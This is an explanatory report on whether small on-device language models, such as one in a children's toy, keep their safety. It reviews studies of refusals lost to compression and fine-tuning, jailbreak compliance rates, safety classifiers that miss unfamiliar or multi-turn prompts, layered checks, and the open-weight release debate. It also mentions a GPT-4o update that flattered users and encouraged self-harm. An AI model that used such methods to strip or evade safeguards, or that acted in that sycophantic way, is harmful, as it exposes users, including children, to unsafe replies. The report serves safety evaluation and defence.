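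Developers can also compress the cache, the stored numbers that represent the conversation so far, which would help a device with a long system prompt. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusal rates barely changed at 8 and 4 bits. At 2 bits, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 8.1%, though some of the other replies may have been nonsense. These results are a reason to test PrismML's 27-billion-parameter phone model, whose weights take just over 1 bit each, before relying on its refusals.

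Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, which would take 1 GB instead of 0.5 GB for the bear. A manufacturer that can't spare the memory has to compare its own 4-bit copy with the original. Kadadekar offers a quick preliminary check, based on the dangerous versions' tendency to lose their stock refusal openings and ramble instead. It flagged all ten dangerous versions and passed 23 of the other 35, but Kadadekar had tuned it on those same versions.

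### How small models respond to harmful requests

Compression can only preserve refusals that the model already had. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 63 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 70 forbidden questions, asked both plainly and with seven kinds of jailbreak. Twenty-four models (38.1%) complied with more than half of the plain requests, and 30 (47.6%) complied with more than 40% of requests on average across all eight conditions.

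Not all of that compliance was dangerous, because the questions covered 14 categories from AI companies' usage policies, including legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm. Nearly every model answered the questions about lobbying and government decisions, while most refused questions about hate speech and pornography much more often.

Model size explained little of the variation in compliance. In the SmolLM family, compliance with plain requests rose from 48.6% at 135 million parameters to 71.4% at 1.7 billion. In Qwen2.5, it was 12.9% at 0.5 billion, 8.6% at 1.5 billion and 25.7% at 7 billion. Earlier studies also disagree about the effect of size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reviews one that found no link within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and another that found a 1.6-billion-parameter model about four times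 easier to attack with plain requests than a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

How the developers trained a model mattered more. A 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model complied with 18.6% of plain requests after supervised training, and a version with preference training complied with 45.7%. Q-resafe uses the same kind of preference training to restore refusals, so the training examples probably matter more than the algorithm. Distillation also mattered. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model complied with 27.1% of plain requests, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

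Architecture may matter as well. RecurrentGemma 2B, which processes text differently from most language models, had the lowest average, at 14%, but it was not tested on three of the jailbreaks, including the most effective one. The conventional Gemma 2B averaged about 29% over the five conditions used for both models, so the missing tests do not explain all of RecurrentGemma's advantage.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to be responsible, which lowered the rate by at most 10% overall. Against the most effective jailbreak, the reminder helped models with good safety training considerably but did little for the rest.

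d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran a smaller test that includes a 2026 model. They gave four models 137 harmful prompts, three times each, and an automatic judge counted a reply as harmful only if it was unsafe, relevant and useful.

| Model | Harmful replies | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 46.7% | 102 of 137 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.2% | 74 of 137 |
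| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.6% | 10 of 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 2.9% | 8 of 137 |

The newest model did worst. The last column is more relevant to the older brother, who can ask again. Gemma 3 1B refused or gave a harmless reply about 71% of the time, but over half of the prompts drew a harmful reply within three tries of the same wording.

As with the classifiers, rates from different tests aren't comparable. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 2.9% of the time here, 27.1% in Wang's test of plain requests and 88.2% in Fu's.

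Some low rates of harmful compliance reflect a failure to understand the requests. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) counts such failures separately from refusals. On a mix of plain and disguised requests, harmful compliance was 1.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, 2.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 50.1% for Mistral 7B. But the Llama model failed to understand 28.1% of the requests and the Gemma model 17.2%. A more capable replacement might understand those requests and comply.

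A model that refuses often will not necessarily resist harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. In Deniz's test, by contrast, the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Testing with both kinds of request is therefore necessary to distinguish a model that is hard to trick from one that is merely annoying.

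### When the owner changes the weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), Gemma 2 9B complied with one of 20 harmful requests, while a copy with its refusals removed complied with all 20. The altered copy still had a strong internal signal for harmful content, so a buyer checking only for that signal could mistake it for a safe model.

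Owners can also weaken refusals by accident, as *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes. Several defences are meant to keep a model safe while someone trains it for a new task, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares five of them on Qwen3.5 4B. The table shows the results for school mathematics, where a lower harm score means a safer model.

| Defence | Harm score after fine-tuning | Mathematics accuracy |
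|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 63.3% |
| Vaccine | 0.697 | 37.8% |
| Booster | 0.715 | 42.7% |
| Lisa | 0.532 | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | 0.656 | 65.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 0.358 | 13.5% |

The safety-trained model started with a harm score of 0.350 and an accuracy of 17.0%. Only SafeLoRA kept the harm score near that level, and it did so by preventing the model from learning any mathematics. Tests of this kind usually mix harmful examples into the task data, so the mathematics may not have caused the rise in harm. Lisa, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA can also help only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them. A careful app developer might, but an owner who wants to remove the refusals won't.

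Tamper-resistant training is meant to defend against that owner. The model's maker repeatedly simulates an owner's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempt fails, while continuing to train the model on useful tasks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in 2024 that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way withstood most of their attempts, some of which ran for thousands of training steps, but lost some general ability. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat the defence. An owner can keep trying methods that the maker didn't think to simulate.

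### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, fine-tuning cannot uncover it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents with knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtering withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had, and did not reduce the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

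Filtering might suit small models especially well because they can store fewer facts and are worse at working out what they were never taught. An offline device also can't search the web for the missing material, although its user can still type it in.

It is less clear how much small models know. Wang and colleagues found that the weakest models' harmful replies were often repetitive and short on detail, which suggests filtering would have little to remove. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test about crime, Gemma 2B usually refused, but when a jailbreak succeeded, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models. A 2-billion-parameter model can evidently hold enough knowledge for filtering to matter.

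Distillation can reintroduce what a filter removed from a small model's training data if the larger teacher model was trained on unfiltered data. The small model's maker then also has to filter either the teacher's replies or the teacher's own training data. An app developer who starts from somebody else's finished model can't do either.

Filtering training data also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Any model that can tell a story has been trained on text that covers what a sword does, and "Where do you live?" is common in children's phrasebooks. Removing such text would also remove what makes the bear worth talking to.

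### Tests that would settle the question

Almost none of these figures apply directly to a child playing normally, because researchers measured them on harmful requests and she is asking for something like a pirate story. The deciding test compares the original model with the bear's exact 4-bit copy on ordinary play. If 2% of the original's replies are unsafe, the manufacturer would need about 3,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Automatic labelling makes it practical to label that many, provided that people check a sample from both versions. If the rates match, compression is no reason to distrust the model for this child.

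The older brother needs only one unsafe reply from the bear, so the relevant measure is the share of determined people who can get one in an afternoon. The manufacturer could estimate this share by recruiting testers who adapt their attempts to the bear's replies. On present evidence, a 1-billion-parameter model would probably fail this test, so its trained-in refusals would need another safeguard. This judgement would be wrong if few testers succeeded even after hours of trying.

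Ordinary refusals have already failed against owners who alter the weights, but whether filtering the training data holds up is still an open question. To test it, researchers could train 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models with and without the filter, then let outside teams fine-tune all four on the same budget. Filtering suits small models better if the removed knowledge takes more fine-tuning to restore in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model, each measured relative to its unfiltered counterpart. Even then, the toy bear's owner could replace its model with an unfiltered one from the internet, so the result matters more to a company deciding whether to publish weights than to one selling a toy.

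## Whether small classifiers catch unfamiliar requests, and what layering adds

If the bear's trained-in refusals can fail, a separate safety classifier has to catch what they miss. But a classifier also learns from examples and may do much worse on requests unlike them, and children say many things that no dataset contains.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The drop ranged from 6.5 percentage points for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B to 57.2 for Qwen3Guard 8B, which had the best score on the public prompts.

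| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, both sets | Harmless prompts allowed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
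| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |

A classifier's accuracy can drop only slightly on new prompts and still be poor. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was right only about half the time on each set, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its drop was also smaller than the roughly 8-point margin of error on each score for the new prompts.

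The mix of prompts explains some of the drops in accuracy. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145), and a classifier that rarely blocks anything will do badly on a set that is nearly all harmful. If Llama Guard 3 8B had caught the same share of harmful prompts and allowed the same share of harmless ones in both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen by about 24 points. The actual fall was 26 points. The classifier was hardly worse on new prompts than on familiar ones because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

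The same calculation explains only about 3 of Qwen3Guard's 57 points. Qwen3Guard labelled 49 of the new prompts correctly, so even if all 49 were harmful, it would have caught only 36% of the new harmful prompts, compared with about 90% of the public ones. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3, the other two classifiers with good overall scores, caught at most half of the new harmful prompts.

### Why the good classifiers did worse

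One possible reason is that the classifiers trained on the public prompts, or on close copies of them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 184-million-parameter detector scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts it had not seen. But its developers built the detector to spot attempts to override a model's instructions, and the unseen prompts mostly tested detection of plain harmful requests, so it may have failed because this was a different task.

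The loss in performance can be much smaller when researchers control what a classifier trains on. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the best F1 on one public test was 87.5% for a small classifier trained on matching data and 82.1% for one trained on a different dataset. Classifiers of this kind have 86 to 304 million parameters, so even very small ones can apply some of what they learn to unfamiliar data.

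Young's new prompts were also subtler than the public ones, and Young acknowledges that they may favour styles expected to succeed. The test therefore mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty, and separating the two would take new prompts that are no harder than the old ones. Some classifiers do well on newer tests. On *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 classifiers, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and had a false alarm rate of 9.1%.

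Disagreements over labels add to the uncertainty. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed a sample of its classifier's errors on public tests and judged 77% of the apparent misses to be harmless prompts with the wrong label, such as "Tell me a joke about men". The figure may be too high, because the developers were judging their own product by their own rules. But a classifier trained on wrong labels will learn their mistakes, and will then seem to get worse on a test labeled by somebody else.

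Overlap with training data may therefore not be the main cause. Either way, a developer can't assume that a high score on public prompts will hold for a new product.

### Whether smaller classifiers generalise better

Young found that in two model families the smaller classifier was more accurate overall. ShieldGemma 2B scored 62.4% and the 9B version 54.7%, while Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% and the 8B version 48.4%. Young suggests that smaller models may memorise less of their training data.

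Accuracy is a poor measure here, because 65% of all the prompts were harmful. A program that blocked everything would have scored 65%, better than any of these four. Llama Guard 3 1B gained its lead by blocking more of everything, including about a third of the harmless prompts. Its d′, by the signal detection formulas used earlier, is about 0.6, compared with 1.1 for the 8B version, so the larger model was better at telling harmful from harmless. (This counts every error as a wrong verdict, although some outputs contained no readable verdict.)

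ShieldGemma 2B keeps a slight lead on this measure, at 1.5 against 1.3. But its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions, a far bigger difference than that between the two sizes. On the public tests in *HaloGuard 1.0*, larger classifiers did slightly better within each family. Qwen3Guard's average F1 rose from 84.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 86.2% at 8 billion. A manufacturer seems to lose little by choosing a small classifier, but there is no good evidence of any benefit besides lower memory use.

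Two of the classifiers sometimes answered the request instead of labelling it. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of those answers were harmful. Developers can prevent this by restricting the classifier's output to its labels, as Meta did with its compressed Llama Guard.

### Other languages and longer conversations

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions written by 155 African professionals, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. Language models turned the questions into conversations and safety policies, and the researchers had them translated into ten African languages. Seven of the eight classifiers tested did worse in those languages than in English.

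| Classifier | Reads the written policy | F1 in English | F1 in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 50.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 63.7% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard 7B | No | 58.3% | 60.9% |
| DynaGuard 8B | Yes | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 97.3% | 78.3% |

The first three have fixed categories and do not receive the policy that defines a violation, which helps explain their low scores even in English. Translation errors may account for some of the drop, although the researchers discarded the worst translations.

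The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has the opposite problem: it flags too many safe prompts. It flagged 68.5% of them in Indic languages and 62.7% in South-East Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. It also missed more harmful prompts in Indic languages (5.8%) than in English (0.3%), so changing the threshold would not solve the problem. With this model, the bear could refuse most of what a Hindi-speaking child says.

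The largest models no longer have this weakness in their own refusals. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test in ten languages and found that the gap between widely spoken languages and those with little training data had shrunk to one percentage point or less for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Better training might also narrow the gap for small classifiers, but the 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard still flagged 60.7% of safe prompts in Indic languages.

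Conversations are hard to screen because several harmless messages can add up to a harmful request. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compares classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random unsafe conversation a higher risk score than a random safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On computer-generated conversations, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B both scored almost 1. On three-turn conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 but Llama Guard fell to 0.695. Qwen3Guard's result may overstate how well it detects harm, because the safe and unsafe conversations came from different collections and a classifier could partly tell them apart by style.

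Larger classifiers can miss harmful requests too. In *PsychoPass* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught only 24.2% of hostile six-turn conversations. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that several classifiers become much less accurate when the decisive words come early in a long text.

These studies all used written text. The bear's classifier would receive a speech recogniser's transcript of a five-year-old's speech, with unfinished sentences and misheard words. A good score on typed prompts is weak evidence of how well it would work on those transcripts.

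### What two checks achieve together

A manufacturer that doesn't trust one check may add another. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of unsafe items, and the software blocks anything that either one flags. Together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they fail on exactly the same items.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses:

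joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

False alarms add up instead of multiplying, because either check can block a safe item. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the pair blocks up to 10% of safe items.

| How the two checks' errors relate | Unsafe items missed by both | Safe items blocked by either |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 9.75% |
| Correlation of 0.43 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
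| Always the same items | 10% | 5% |

The manufacturer could instead block only what both checks flag. If the checks' errors were independent, this would cut false alarms to 0.25% but raise misses to 19%.

The middle row uses a correlation from an experiment in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Using judges from different companies barely helped.

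A judge combined with 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the combination missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Those figures count a referral to a human as a catch, but an offline toy has nobody to refer to. When referrals don't count as catches, the two judges together missed 6.3%, while the rules and the judge still missed 1.3%.

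Yang did not establish that the rules and judges are independent, and nobody in the experiment was adapting to the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for. On another team's dataset, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges overlapped considerably.

Improving one check doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's misses fell by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. Combining checks can also block more harmless requests than their separate scores suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, which together refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% expected from their separate scores.

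For the bear, these results are a reason to pair a classifier with a different kind of check. A simple rule could search every draft reply for questions about addresses, streets or schools, using almost no memory. A list of approved replies differs even more from a classifier, because it doesn't depend on judging text at all.

A second classifier would help less. The older brother has about an 80% chance of getting past the bear's current classifier at least once in ten attempts. Adding a second classifier with the same 15% miss rate and independent errors would cut this to about 20%. If the two classifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.43, his chance would still be about 55%, before allowing for what he learns from his failures.

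### SAFESHIELD's four decisions

SAFESHIELD, the system by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, arranges several checks around a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It makes four decisions about each request:

1. Admission decides whether to process the request. A match with a list of harmless patterns lets it in. Otherwise, the system rejects it if either a set of rules or Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier flags it.
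2. Routing decides how to handle it. The system finds similar examples, and a language model uses them to identify what the user wants. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, triggers special instructions for the reply.
3. Evidence decides whether a collection of documents contains something relevant enough to base the answer on. If it doesn't, the model answers without documents.
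4. Release decides whether the user sees the reply. The system checks it for harmful content, compares it with other replies to the same request to see whether they agree, and checks it against any documents used.

On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for Qwen alone. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.5%. The d′, which measures how well a system tells harmful prompts from harmless ones regardless of how readily it blocks, is about 2.4 for SAFESHIELD and 2.7 for Qwen alone. SAFESHIELD therefore caught more harmful prompts mainly because it blocked more readily. Qwen refused only three harmless prompts, so its d′ is too uncertain to conclude that SAFESHIELD's extra checks made it worse at telling the two apart.

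Zhou and colleagues then removed checks and tested the system on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public dataset.

| Version | Prompts that drew an unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25% |
| Without the output check | 0.25% |
| Without the input check | 6.75% |
| Without either | 16.5% |
| Qwen alone | 15.75% |

The output check clearly helped when there was no input check. With both in place, only one prompt in 400 got through, and removing the output check didn't change that number, so the test was too easy to measure what the output check adds to the input check. On a more varied set of 600 cases, some of which the researchers created, the system correctly handled 81% of harmful requests and 70% of the cases about unsafe output.

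Two other experiments kept all the checks but broke the connections between them. In one, the system recorded its admission decisions without enforcing them, and the share of harmful requests it stopped unsurprisingly fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

In the other, more informative experiment, the system still found documents and used them to write its answers, but the release check no longer received them. The accuracy of its release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5% over 200 examples, mainly because it blocked good answers. The share of blocked replies rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the replies that got through were about as faithful to the documents as before. A final check without access to an answer's sources may therefore make a product much less useful without making it safer.

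SAFESHIELD handles each request separately, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. The experiment with documents is also barely relevant to a toy that makes up stories, because there is no source to check a story against.

### Whether the whole chain fits on a device

Zhou and colleagues don't report their hardware, how much memory the system used, or whether they compressed the model. By the formula given earlier, Qwen3-4B needs about 2 GB at 4 bits per weight. That is all the memory an app can rely on with an 8 GB phone, and the system also needs memory for Prompt Guard, the documents, and the software that finds similar text. The whole system might fit in the 6 GB that PrismML expects to be available on a 12 GB iPhone.

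It would not fit in the bear, whose main model takes up half a gigabyte. The manufacturer could replace Qwen with the bear's own model, but that model would then have to sort requests, which Gemma 3 1B did poorly in the earlier tests. It would also have to check its own replies, and it may repeat its own mistakes when it does.

Speed is another problem. SAFESHIELD took 0.3 seconds on average for harmful prompts, because it rejected most of them before writing anything. A harmless question about the capital of France took 0.9 seconds, so ordinary users wait longest. A toy's hardware would be much slower. At 8 tokens a second, a 40-token reply takes 5 seconds, and generating five more replies to check whether they agree would take another 25 seconds. The bear would have to drop this agreement check, which suits factual answers better than stories.

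### A test on the real toy

To find out whether layering works in the bear, the manufacturer would have to test the finished toy, with its compressed models and microphone. The test conversations should be recordings of children playing, made with their parents' consent after the developers finished training the classifiers, and should cover every language the toy is sold in. People who did not help build the checks should label the bear's draft replies.

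Each check should judge every draft, including those that another check has already blocked. Otherwise, nobody can count how often two checks fail together. About 500 unsafe drafts would be enough to measure this for two checks that each miss 10%. Both checks would miss about 5 of those drafts if their errors were independent, about 24 if their errors had a correlation of 0.43, and 50 if they missed the same drafts. If 1 in 50 drafts is unsafe, as assumed earlier, the manufacturer would have to collect about 25,000 drafts to find 500 unsafe ones.

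The same recordings would show how often the checks interrupt harmless play and how long the child waits for an answer. If the second check catches few unsafe drafts that the first misses, the manufacturer should remove it and use the memory for something else. The recruited testers who stand in for the older brother should also try the complete toy, first with one check and then with both.

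## Whether the release of small open-weight models should be restricted

The bear's owner can replace its model with any other that fits in the toy's memory, so what she can make it do depends partly on which models others have published. Model makers publish small open-weight models freely, and some people think the makers should have to meet conditions first.

The dispute became prominent in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's release set off an industry campaign against restrictions. Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a phone, and some of the arguments about it are much weaker for models with a few billion parameters.

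### Three views on release

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that developers can't easily add guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. But he opposes a ban, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

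Many technology companies favour open release. Well over 100 of them signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Google, Microsoft, Liquid AI and PrismML, which all make models for phones or laptops. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that openness lets more people find weaknesses and build safeguards. They want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

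This second view relies on safeguards that developers don't yet have. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical protections for open-weight models immature. Amodei also thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

A third view is that rules should apply to what people do with small models, because the models themselves add little danger. This view extends an argument about open models in general. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), if an open model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, "its net added risk is minimal". The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone.

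The three views are closer on small models than on large ones. Amodei welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models from testing, and the bear's 1-billion-parameter model would almost certainly be exempt. The remaining disagreement is whether a model of a few billion parameters is capable enough to need a test, or soon will be.

### Why a release can't be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reverse a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering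 the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

Small models are even harder to withdraw than large ones. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB, so most of its users rent access from a hosting company, which can stop offering it. The bear's model fits on a cheap memory stick and runs on almost any computer.

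A developer can't recall open weights after releasing them, even if the model proves dangerous. This is a reason to test the model first, though it doesn't show that the release would be harmful. If the model is harmless, a month of testing delays users by a month. How much testing is justified depends on how likely the model is to cause harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

### The marginal-risk test

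Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose scammers in one country defraud 1,000 people a month when a company releases a new 3-billion-parameter model. The scammers start using it for a fifth of their messages, and the number of victims rises to 1,010 a month. About 200 of those victims lose money to messages written with the new model, but the marginal harm is 10 victims a month, because most of the scammers using it would otherwise have used another tool.

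The result depends heavily on which other tools the comparison includes.

| What scammers could use instead | What the new model adds |
|---|---|
| A search engine | Replies tailored to each victim, in fluent language |
| A large hosted model | Secrecy, because no company can read the messages or close the account |
| A larger open-weight model on a laptop | The ability to run on cheaper hardware |
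| An older open-weight model of the same size | Somewhat better writing |

The new model might add a good deal of harm compared with a search engine alone, but it adds little compared with everything already available, because a scammer with a laptop can already get good writing and secrecy from a larger model. A fair test has to include all the realistic alternatives, including the older models in the last row, because they will remain available.

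The test can miss the combined effect of many releases. If 20 releases each raise the number of victims by 1%, every company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but together they raise the number by 22% (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the risk at a fixed date, but each company would then be held partly responsible for its competitors' earlier releases.

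Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical questions related to biological risk. The model is about 15 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its marginal risk over those open models was therefore probably small. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the baseline risk had itself become high.

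A comparison made on release day can also become outdated, because people may later fine-tune the model for a harmful purpose. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore calls for explicit triggers for further evaluation. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the alternatives.

### How quickly small models catch up

Small models have improved rapidly on tests of reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model from July 2023 solved about 15% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026 solved 93%, according to the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026).

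GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, is a better guide to how far small models are behind large ones. One score in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), and the research group Epoch AI collected the rest.

| Small model | Score | Leading models with similar scores | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 30% | GPT-4, June 2023 (31%) | 10 months |
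| EXAONE Deep 7.8B, March 2025 | 63% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 6 months |
| Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 11 months |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, tested August 2026 | 67% | o1-mini (62%) and o1, December 2024 (75%) | under 2 years |

On this test, a model that runs on a phone can match the best models of one or two years earlier. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though. Artificial Analysis tested a compressed phone version of Nanbeige with a limit on output length, which may have lowered its score. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, which would raise their scores.

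Small models are still much weaker in two respects that matter for misuse. They store few facts. The best phone model that Artificial Analysis tested answered only 15% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge. They also rarely finish tasks with many steps, and score near zero on Artificial Analysis's tests of large-scale agentic work. A small model could write a convincing scam message, but it would be a poor source of obscure technical knowledge and couldn't reliably carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

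Newer models are only partly reducing these weaknesses. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general capability. In *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B scores 216 on this index, while the company's older and larger LFM2.5-2.6B scores 171. The best model in that class scores 242. In *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which covers the next class up, the best model has 33 billion parameters and scores 306.

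People often call models of around 30 billion parameters small too, though they are much more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at its medium and low effort settings, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Both can run on a laptop when compressed. But both did far worse than GPT-5 on factual knowledge, and more reasoning didn't close the gap.

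The debate is still mostly about larger models. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Hedlin cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the lag in cyber capabilities is four to seven months. These estimates are almost no help in judging the danger of a model small enough to run in a toy.

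Small models could still cross a threshold for mandatory testing later. If lawmakers set the threshold at the reasoning ability of a leading model from late 2026, and small models remain up to two years behind, some models that run on phones would cross it by late 2028. They would probably take much longer to cross a threshold that also included factual knowledge and long tasks. Whether small models must be tested therefore depends as much on the choice of tests as on the number of parameters.

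### How many copies and altered versions exist

Most downloads of open-weight models are of small ones. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found that models under 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads. They give two totals for downloads up to March 2026, 2.04 billion and over 3 billion. People and programs had therefore downloaded these smaller models about 1.5 billion times by the first total, or about 2.3 billion times or more by the second.

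Download counts are a poor measure of use. They can be too high because automated software often downloads the same small model repeatedly for testing, or too low because a toy company can download a model once and install it in a million toys. Google reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models and over 100,000 variants, but most variants are adaptations for ordinary purposes.

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. About 41% of all the entries it found had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits ordinary laptops.

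The supply of altered models has also grown quickly. Before November 2025, when an automated tool for removing refusals came into use, people published about 89 new ones a month. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month.

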